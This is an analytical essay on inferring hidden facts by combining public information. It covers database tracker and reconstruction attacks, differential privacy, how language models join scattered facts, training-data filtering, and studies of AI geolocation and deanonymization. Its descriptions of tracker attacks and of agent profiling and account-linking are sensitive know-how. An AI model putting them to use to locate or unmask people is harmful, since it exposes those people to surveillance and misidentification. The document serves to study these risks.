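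In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the public record supports 40 of the answers. One reader gets 30 of those 40 right and guesses at the other 60, getting 24 right, so its accuracy is 54%. A second reader gets 36 of the 40 right and declines to answer the rest, so its accuracy is 36%. The second reader is better at reading the record but has the lower score. If the first reader got all 40 right and guessed as before, it would reach 64%, and a better model could improve on that only by guessing better.

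Most of the correct answers that Al Ameen's program gave about sixteen invented firms were guesses. The test supplied 18 months of public documents and asked 128 questions about matters such as ownership, finances, hiring and pending deals. Al Ameen could score 1,842 firm-and-question pairs. Always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, was right on 479 of them, or 26%. The program got 512 right, but it labelled 465 of those as guesses of this kind. In 359 of the 465, the guess was "no", for example to whether an acquisition was pending. Firms don't announce that no acquisition is pending, so Al Ameen argues that there was no evidence to find and that nothing had leaked.

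On a similar test with sixteen invented people, always guessing the most common answer was right 53% of the time. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of a high score for inferring personal details may come from how common most people's details are.

Of the 56 questions that none of the six readers ever answered correctly, 19 received no substantive answer. These concerned facts that firms seldom publish, such as their total debt, their ultimate owner and how many months of cash they had left. To check whether the questions themselves were too hard, Al Ameen chose twenty of the 56 and added articles to the record that stated the answers plainly. The four language models then recovered between 51% and 73% of the added facts. This suggests that the models had failed on these questions mainly because the record lacked the answers. But they may also have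 missed answers that the original documents supported only indirectly, because reading a plain statement is easier than making an inference.

The figure of 56 depends on the readers, and it was 61 before Al Ameen added the latest one. Al Ameen calls it an upper bound on the unsupported questions, because a better reader might recover more answers. It could also be too low, because a reader that correctly guesses the answer to an unsupported question removes that question from the count. A separate audit of the models' correct answers suggests that this happened. When a correct answer came with an accurate quotation, the quoted text established the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

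Al Ameen, an independent researcher working alone, wrote both the test and one of the systems in it, and read the invented firms' records many times while building the program. That familiarity can make its results misleading. On the added articles, the program recovered 80% of the facts after Al Ameen had adapted it to their wording, but 16% when another model rewrote the same facts in unfamiliar wording and the program was left unchanged. No human has labelled which questions the records really support, so the study has no measured leakage rate. It also gives no margins of error.

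The definition of support is also too narrow for mosaic inference. Al Ameen counts a record as supporting an answer only if the record states or entails that answer. Ten independent clues could make a takeover 98% likely without entailing it, so a correct answer based on them would count as a lucky guess. The decomposition works well for facts stated somewhere, but for conclusions drawn from weak clues, a better measure of what the record gives away is how probable it makes the conclusion.

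### Why it is hard to check each release

Statistical agencies and hospitals face the mosaic problem whenever they publish figures about groups and promise to keep individual records private. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives a simple example. If a department with only one female professor publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for its male professors, anyone can subtract the second from the first to find her salary.

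Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a database can reveal one person's data even if it refuses questions about very small groups and about nearly everyone. The second restriction is needed because subtracting the answer for nearly everyone from the total gives the answer for the small group left out. In their example, a college has twelve employees, and the database answers only questions about groups of two to ten. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database will not give her salary directly. But it will give the total salary for all five women, $90,000, and for the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

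They call the second group a tracker. This tracker works only against Dodd, but a general tracker works against anyone in the database. In the same college, "male" is a general tracker. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is male or Dodd ($119,000) and of everyone who is female or Dodd ($90,000). Together, these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the college's total of $194,000 leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000. The questioner can identify Dodd by her sex, department and job, so this works even if the database doesn't accept names.

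Denning and colleagues prove that almost every database has a general tracker. Finding one is usually easy. Raising the minimum group size enough to stop trackers would make the database useless for statistics. The researchers conclude that a database cannot keep information about individuals completely secret while giving exact statistics on any group a user chooses.

These attacks combine several answers that are each harmless alone, so a rule that examines each question separately will miss them. *Secure Databases* (1979) made the same criticism of access controls, which kept no history of the information already given out.

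Keeping a history of past answers helps only up to a point. The database could refuse questions about groups that overlap too much, but publishing one figure for the whole population would then rule out most other figures. Denning and Schlorer describe a better system, which records what users could deduce from all the answers so far and refuses any question that would expose an exact individual value. Users could still deduce good approximations. Choosing the largest set of figures that is safe to release is also an NP-complete problem, so no known method always solves it quickly. Denning and Schlorer still thought that simple limits combined with added noise could give acceptable protection in many applications.

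A company's public record lacks even these defences because, unlike a database, it has no single operator who sees every question and can refuse to answer. Regulators, customers, journalists and former staff all add to the record without coordinating what they publish. None of them knows which item will be the last one needed to infer a secret, so nobody can withhold it.

### Reconstruction from approximate answers

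If exact answers are the problem, an agency could give approximate ones. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how large the errors would need to be. They imagined a database with one yes-or-no entry for each of n people. A user may ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes", and the database adds an error to every answer. Their main result, as restated in *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011), is that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire database from a number of questions that grows only a little faster than n.

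The attack needs no AI and consists of finding a database that fits all the approximate answers. If a candidate database is wrong about a substantial share of the people, its count for a randomly chosen group will typically differ from the true count by on the order of the square root of n, the number of people in the database. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than that, some of the answers will rule the candidate out. After enough random questions, only candidates that are nearly right remain, and linear programming, a standard technique, finds one efficiently. In a database of 10,000 people, the square root is 100, so answers that are off by only a few people offer little protection once there are enough of them.

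An attacker who could ask exponentially many questions would succeed even if the errors were far larger, on the order of n, and errors that large would make the statistics useless. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes later attacks that work even when nearly 24% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the general lesson, called the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", that overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy.

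*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) points out that the theorem applies in principle to fixed published tables as well as live databases, if the tables have enough cells. The paper also notes that a statistical agency that fixes the number of tables in advance can still choose enough noise to protect them.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports an attack of this kind on Diffix, a working query system designed to protect privacy. The original attack needed a complete list of the identifiers in the database, which not every attacker would have. In simulations, its accuracy depended on the size of the database, the amount of noise and the number of questions. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that the theorem assumes yes-or-no records and errors with a fixed maximum, and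 does not mean that every database has a unique reconstruction.

The public record on a company or an army is even further from the theorem's assumptions, because a reader can't choose random groups and get a count for each, but has to use whatever others have published. So the theorem doesn't prove that such a record determines the organization's secrets. It does show that keeping each item vague is not enough protection when a reader has many independent items on the same subject.

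### What differential privacy guarantees

The discovery of reconstruction attacks led directly to differential privacy, a way of adding random noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method M of producing statistics is differentially private, with parameter ε, if for every set of possible results T,

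P[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ T]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is close to 1 when ε is small.

This factor limits how strong a clue can be in Bayes's rule. Suppose someone knows every record in a database except one person's, and is comparing two possibilities for that record. A release with ε = 0.1 can multiply the odds by at most 1.11. Ten such releases can multiply them by at most 2.7, which would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to just under 0.3%. With ε = 1.1, a single release could triple the odds, and ten could raise the same probability to 98%, as the ten independent clues did. The operator must therefore add up ε across releases and stop when the total reaches a set limit, often called a privacy budget. A reader who doesn't know the total can learn little from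 a claim that a system "uses differential privacy".

Differential privacy's guarantee covers what a person's own record adds to the results, but not conclusions that would have been the same without that record. For example, if a study finds that most workers in a trade have damaged lungs, an insurer can draw a conclusion about a worker who never took part. Near, Darais and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, count revealing useful information about the population as part of the goal.

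Many of the secrets in earlier cases were facts about an organisation, not about one person. A differentially private table could hide whether a particular soldier belongs to a unit while publishing the unit's size quite accurately, and the army may want to hide that size. Treating the whole unit as a single record would protect its size, but would require so much noise that the published figure would be of little use.

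The method also works only for data that have not yet been released. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* describes a "no free lunch" result, which shows that once an agency has released exact statistics, adding noise to its later answers cannot protect people. Nobody has kept a privacy budget for the public record as a whole. A company can count its own disclosures, but its suppliers and the local planning office also publish information about it, without adding noise.

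## How language models join scattered facts

The facts that support a conclusion about a company are usually in different places. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes two routes by which a language model can join them. On the search route, the model looks through documents when someone asks a question, and it can usually search and reason at length before it answers. This takes only a search engine and a fairly capable model. On the training route, the model has no documents to consult and relies on what it learned in training. The conclusion would then be in the model's weights, and there would be no search for anyone to notice.

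### Facts that an agent finds

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that compiles a profile of a person from public web pages, in order to measure how exposed people are. It starts from a name and an affiliation, and works in rounds:

1. The model writes search queries based on what it has found so far.
2. It scores each short search result for relevance, for novelty and for how likely the page is to contain more, and opens only the pages that score well.
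3. It extracts the passages, pictures and links that concern the person, and checks that they concern the right one.
4. It compares this evidence with its notes, and adds, updates or deletes facts.
5. It looks for conclusions that follow from several sources together, and lists gaps for the next round to fill.

Chen and colleagues sort the results into facts stated on a page, facts implied by a single document, and facts that the agent can infer only by combining sources. Their example of the last kind is the name of an anonymous social media user, which the agent could infer from two of the user's posts and a conference's list of accepted papers.

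### An invented example

Suppose Brightwater, an invented company in Bristol that makes water sensors, plans to open a second laboratory but has not announced where. A user asks an agent for the location. The agent breaks the question into parts: whether the company is expanding, where it is hiring, and whether anyone has applied to build suitable premises. It searches for these and finds three documents.

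| Document | What it states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Job advert, March | Brightwater wants technicians to train in Bristol and move to "our northern lab" in the autumn | The town |
| Conference talk, April | Brightwater's next lab will have a 12-metre test tank | The region |
| Planning notice, May | A property firm wants to turn a warehouse in Hull into a laboratory with a 12-metre water tank | The tenant |

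The agent turns each document into short claims, each with a date and a source. The advert and the talk both name Brightwater, so they are easy to connect once the agent has checked that they mean the same Brightwater. The planning notice names only the property firm, so the agent can connect it to the company only through the tank, the region and the timing. It therefore has to consider both that the tenant may be Brightwater and that a university in Hull may be extending its marine laboratory. A good agent would also search for the university's building plans, because finding them would weaken the case for Brightwater, and finding none would strengthen it a little.

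Even in this small case, the agent can count the same clue more than once. If three recruitment sites repost the advert and a local newspaper rewrites the planning notice, the agent has seven pages but still only three independent clues. Chen and colleagues' agent scores results for novelty partly to avoid reading the same thing twice, but a rewritten copy can look new.

An agent can also invent a link. It might note that the property firm is Brightwater's landlord, though this isn't in any document. The guess looks like any other fact in the notes, and the agent bases its next queries on it. The agent may then find a lot about the property firm and treat it all as evidence about Brightwater. Chen and colleagues' design limits this problem by including the original name and affiliation at every step, and by allowing later evidence to delete an earlier fact. But the agent can delete a mistake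 this way only if it finds evidence against it.

The third error, guessing from a base rate, is harder to see because the guess can be correct. If the agent had found only the job advert, it might have answered "Manchester" because many companies open northern offices there. To detect such guesses, the user can run the agent again without the planning notice, which should make it less confident of "Hull".

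Researchers know little about how often agents make these mistakes. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collecting and analysing public information but little on verifying the results. More than twenty of the studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in a complete open-source intelligence system. That study reported a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The studies also tested agents only in benign conditions, so they don't show what happens when a company plants a misleading job advert.

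Chen and colleagues' agent searched for facts about 30 volunteers, who were first authors of computer science papers. Human checkers accepted between 78% and 93% of the facts it found, depending on the model it used. These figures combine stated and inferred facts, so they don't measure how often the agent joined sources correctly. The agent needed search because the models' weights held almost nothing usable about these people. When the researchers asked five models about them without a search tool, four gave no accurate facts. Some of the models mostly refused to answer, but DeepSeek V3 answered every time and was always wrong.

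### Facts scattered through training

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could use hints in its remaining training documents to work out a fact that its developer had removed from the training text. They called this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model generalises from many examples, and out-of-context because none of those examples is in the prompt.

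Treutlein and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to predict how far and in what direction each lay from known cities. One distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance settles which point is right, so locating the city from distances takes several examples. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby one could reveal the location, and added noise so that the model could not match the distances with figures from its earlier training.

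Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on 25,225 of these examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city, and no example named the city behind a code. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to choose between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, putting an average probability of 57% on the right one. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers compared most of their results with how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code. The models consistently beat that baseline.

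To test how much weak evidence a model can accumulate, the researchers also trained models on single tosses of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' stated answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

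In these tests, training a model on the examples also worked better than putting them in its prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed. But they had chosen tasks that suited fine-tuning and had not let the model reason in writing, so the result is weak evidence of how a current agent would do with the same examples.

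The fine-tuning data were also much tidier than real training text. Every example contained the same kind of clue, and a code name linked the clues. Clues to a real secret would take many forms and be scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to connect such clues in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggested that the ability might grow.

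Later work extended the idea. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts stated earlier in training to explain examples they see later. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models described the behaviour shown in their training examples. In other experiments it describes, models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones. No model in these experiments inferred a real organisation's secret from ordinary training text.

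### Two facts, one answer

Models did worse at combining two plainly stated facts than at averaging thousands of distances, even though combining two facts seems easier. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because one fact links Russ to Hay and another links Hay to the city.

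The models recalled each fact perfectly when asked for it alone. They also answered the two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though their training included the two-hop answers for 450 other families.

The order in which a model looks up facts does not seem to explain the models' scores. A model processes a question through a fixed sequence of layers, so to answer at once it must look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than the one that stores her birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have scored about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the facts into the right layers, and it made almost no difference.

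But the same models could answer immediately when the two facts had appeared in one training document or were both in the prompt. They could often do so when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. For example, a model taught the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Most real secrets are probably closer to this case, because inferring them means joining a new document to common background knowledge.

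A model can also answer questions about real facts correctly without joining those facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because her name and that country often appear together, or because that answer is common. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

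By the start of 2026, larger models had made real progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well models could immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Few training documents are likely to link Tesla's age at death to radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Models released since then do better still.

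In recent experiments, small models are still poor at joining facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt with three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Guessing would score 33%. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments), did not reliably beat that. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that small standard models answered almost no two-hop questions, which require joining two facts, if the linking entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. Their design, which explicitly passes the linking entity from one round of processing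 to the next, answered nearly all of these questions when they trained it only on answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell.

Balesni and colleagues studied these limits because they matter to people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. The limits do little to protect a secret, because someone trying to infer it has no reason to stop the model from reasoning in writing. A model that learned two facts separately can then write down each one and combine them. If the facts are obscure, like those about Chen and colleagues' volunteers, the model may not recall them and then has to search for them.

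### Removing text before training

Developers who want a model not to know about a subject can remove documents on it from the training data. Most leading developers do some of this filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions, but anyone who has the weights can undo that with fairly little further training.

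Removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data need not stop a model from inferring it, as in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with cities. No sentence in their data identified City 50337 as Paris, so to hide the city, a developer would have had to remove the distances. In the Brightwater example, the developer would have to remove an ordinary job advert and an ordinary planning notice, but could pick them out only by already knowing the secret. Filtering is therefore better suited to a known subject than to an unknown combination of harmless items.

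Filters also miss explicit statements. *Shaping capabilities* notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. So when a filtered model outputs a fact the filter was meant to remove, it may have inferred the fact or learned it from a sentence the filter missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the main difficulty with filtering is labelling data accurately at scale, and reports that filtering fails when half of the harmful samples go undetected.

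O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They chose harmless biology facts to stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text.

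The researchers tested the models on a standard set of multiple-choice questions, but found that a reader could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

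The filtered models also relearned slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant text, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two processors, and the models' scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but suggest that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time.

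The near-chance scores are some evidence that these models did not reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining text. But the filter removed whole documents related to the subject, including many harmless ones, so the experiment does not show the effect of deleting only the explicit statements. Many of the questions also asked for particular findings or techniques, which are hard to deduce from general biology, and the models were small and weak by current standards. When O'Brien announced the work online, one commenter objected that a more capable model might derive the removed knowledge from general science, and that preventing this would mean removing the science or the model's ability to reason.

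Supplying the missing text in the prompt undid most of the benefit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject, reduced their ability to use it. No combination of defences worked when the researchers trained a model further and also gave it the text. The effect of supplying text is the more important result for public information, because an agent with a search tool can find the text itself.

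Casper described the findings more strongly when the University of Oxford (2025) announced them, saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien (2026) later wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he had thought a model with a search tool would add little for people who could search for themselves. He changed his mind after seeing how much agents speed up his own programming, which he already knew how to do.

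Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. O'Brien reports that Anthropic reached similar conclusions with a different method, while OpenAI's results were negative. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models and questions why they relearned slowly. It uses the data processing inequality to show that a model trained on completely filtered data holds no information about the particular documents removed. But the remaining safe text can still support the same task, and the speed of relearning depends on how the model's weights are arranged as well as on what it lacks.

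Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model against medical knowledge at intervals throughout training. A model with one billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. This would slow someone who retrains the weights, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could use a medical paper placed in its prompt.

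The Chinese developer Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger scale. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights due for release by 4 November, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data while keeping general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but still beat its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. They also don't show how much of the model's remaining ability came from material the filter missed and how much the model could work out from ordinary programming knowledge.

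## What current models have been shown to infer

The most thorough tests of inference by current models measure how well they can work out where a person lives, where that person took a photograph and which anonymous accounts are theirs. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online posts. A few remarks can be enough. In an example that Chen and colleagues quote, the writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Melbourne is known for hook turns, 34D is a bra size and the series began in 1990, so the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50.

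Researchers have since tested harder inferences and put prices on them.

### Locating photographs

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published tests of three skills that intelligence analysts use to find people. The first was working out where a photograph was taken. The testers used 6,000 Flickr photographs from across the continents whose exact locations they knew, leaving out pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models saw only the picture, without location data or a search tool. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37.0 km, so half its guesses were closer than that. It placed 23.7% of the photographs within a kilometre.

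Anthropic had no human scores for these photographs, so it used scores from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Google Street View image was taken. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players and 1,714 km for players in a much lower division. On this basis, Anthropic says its best models are approaching "superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. The comparison is loose. The players could turn and move around within the scene, which gave them more information than a single photograph, but Flickr users also photograph many things that can't be seen from a road.

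The pictures had been online for years, so the models might also have memorized some of them. Anthropic's testers ran another test on photographs from after the models' training data ended, and the results were similar.

Postma and Ramalho checked the claim independently for Bellingcat, which investigates wars and crimes using public sources (*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, 2026). They used 52 photographs that had never appeared online. Several models placed at least ten of them within a kilometre of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. That is close to Anthropic's result, although the sample was small and the investigators deliberately included difficult photographs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Opus and Fable were among the best performers, so at least two companies have models with this skill.

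Postma and Ramalho nevertheless conclude that people remain necessary, because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. An answer that is 25 km off greatly narrows an investigator's search, but it doesn't identify a building. The remaining error means more work for a newspaper, but it could kill the wrong people if an army uses the answer to choose a target.

A good explanation would help someone check a model's answer, but models are worse at explaining a location than at naming it. *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark that scores the reasoning behind a location, found that large closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5 rivalled human experts at naming the place but explained the evidence less well. Explanations from the open-weight models it tested, from the Llama and Qwen families, were only slightly better than those made up by a language model that was given the right location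 but not the photograph.

### Locating people from their posts

In the second test, the home-finding study, models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users and could search the web. Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the small area where that person posted most often, which for some users may have been an office or a campus. Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km.

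| Model | Weights | Photographs: median error | Photographs within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | Closed | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | Closed | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

An error of 20 km usually means the right metropolitan area, so for most users the models inferred a city rather than an address. For 135 users, or 8% of the total, at least one model was reliably accurate to within a kilometre. The 17 users who revealed their location only through indirect clues were 1% of the total. Both figures count successes by any of six models, so an attacker with only one of them might have located fewer people.

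The check against memorisation, in which the models saw only pseudonyms, shows that they had not learned which pseudonym belonged where. It would not detect a model that had memorised a post's wording and where it came from, and outsiders can't easily test for that. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rigorous tests of whether a particular text was in a model's main training data do no better than guessing, though tests on whole collections of text work better.

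### How far behind the open-weight models are

Kimi K3's median error was about ten times as large as Mythos Preview's on photographs but only 1.3 times as large on posts. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model from China, had a median error of 31.0 km on posts, almost the same as Sonnet 5's.

The gap on photographs also depends on the measure. Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of them within a kilometre, about 70% as many as the best model, Mythos Preview, which placed 23.7%. Kimi K3's median error was much larger because it was far off on many of the other photographs. Somebody who has thousands of photographs and needs to locate only a few people would care more about how many are placed within a kilometre. Sonnet 5, a closed model, had the same median error as Kimi K3 and placed fewer photographs within a kilometre, so closed models are not always better at this task.

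Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead on photographs to better vision and more knowledge of the world. One photograph showed a pub called the Stags Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand, and guessed Melbourne and Wellington. A model that has never learned about the Cape Town pub can't look it up without a search tool. In the test on posts, every model could search, which may be why their scores were so close. If so, giving Kimi K3 a search tool might narrow the gap on photographs too.

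Anthropic suggests that the gap on posts might be wider than it looks, because limits on its tests may have held back the strongest models most. To protect the users' privacy, its testers restricted what the models could search for and did not let them build up a file on a person over several rounds. Neither possibility has been tested in published work, so the size of the gap for an attacker with full use of the web is uncertain.

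### Linking accounts to people

In Anthropic's third test, models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person, and which people were worth an intelligence agency's attention. The testers had a model write 200 sets of posts about fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the links a model proposes that are right) and recall (the share of the real links it finds):

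F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium sets but fell behind on the hard ones, where the posts contained more irrelevant material and the fictional people were more careful. Mythos Preview assessed the median set, which contained about 37,000 words, in about 11 minutes. Anthropic warns that the posts were repetitive and sounded artificial, and treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a measure of how they would do on real accounts.

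*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 real users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers gave the agent a summary of each user's posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and usually declined to answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

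People who publish a link to their real name have not tried hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say they were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users, identifying between 25% and 52% of them with a precision of 72% to 90%.

They also tried the agent on people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic had released interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research and proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of those names correct and found that the other two conflicted with the interviews. This was their most realistic test but the hardest to verify, because they had to judge the matches themselves.

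### What happens at scale

An agent that searches the web is slow to test on thousands of people, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matches two fixed collections of profiles. They tested whether it could find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system shortlists the most similar accounts, uses language models to compare them with the profile, and answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. Shortlisting alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

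A larger pool of accounts gave people little extra protection. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested this.

Every person in that test did have an account among the candidates. In practice, most people an attacker looks for will not, and each of them is a chance for a false match. Let π be the share of people searched for who have an account in the collection. Let t be the share of those people whom the system matches correctly and m the share it matches to the wrong account. Let f be the share of people with no account whom the system matches to someone anyway. Then

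precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Suppose t is 50%, and m and f are both 5%. If everyone has an account, 91% of the matches are right. If only one person in a hundred has one, a search for 10,000 people produces 50 correct matches and 500 wrong ones, so precision falls to 9%. A government that used the same system on a whole population where so few people had accounts would mostly accuse the wrong people.

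Lermen and colleagues claim that their method still works when few accounts have a match. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and tried to match the parts. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find 9% of the matches with 90% precision. That would require a false match for only about one in a million accounts without a match, and they tested only about 5,000 such accounts. A single false match among these would have reduced the precision to about 4%, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which they saw none. A sample of 5,000 is too small to show that the true rate is so low. Their result for collections in which everyone has a match is much better supported.

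Another of their experiments measured the mosaic effect directly. The system had to link users of a general film forum on Reddit to their posts in more specialised film forums, using only what they had written about films. It correctly linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

As in Anthropic's tests, the model may have remembered some of the answers. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most developers train their models on Hacker News and Reddit, but not on LinkedIn profiles. They point out that, at a precision of 99%, the system found 45.1% of people when they let the model reason for longer, compared with 36.0% when they didn't. This suggests that it worked out at least some of the answers.

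A model may also recognise a writer without searching. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus 4.7 Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper gave the model 125 words of an unpublished political column, and it named her. It also recognised her from a film review, some fiction and a school progress report, and a friend got the same result on another computer. Her friends who had published little were harder to identify; for one private message, the model named two of the author's close friends, who had written more in public. Piper found that the reasons the model gave were often wrong. The story concerns one prolific writer and gives no count of successes and failures, but it suggests that a model can recognise the unpublished work of someone who has published a lot.

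### Compiling a profile

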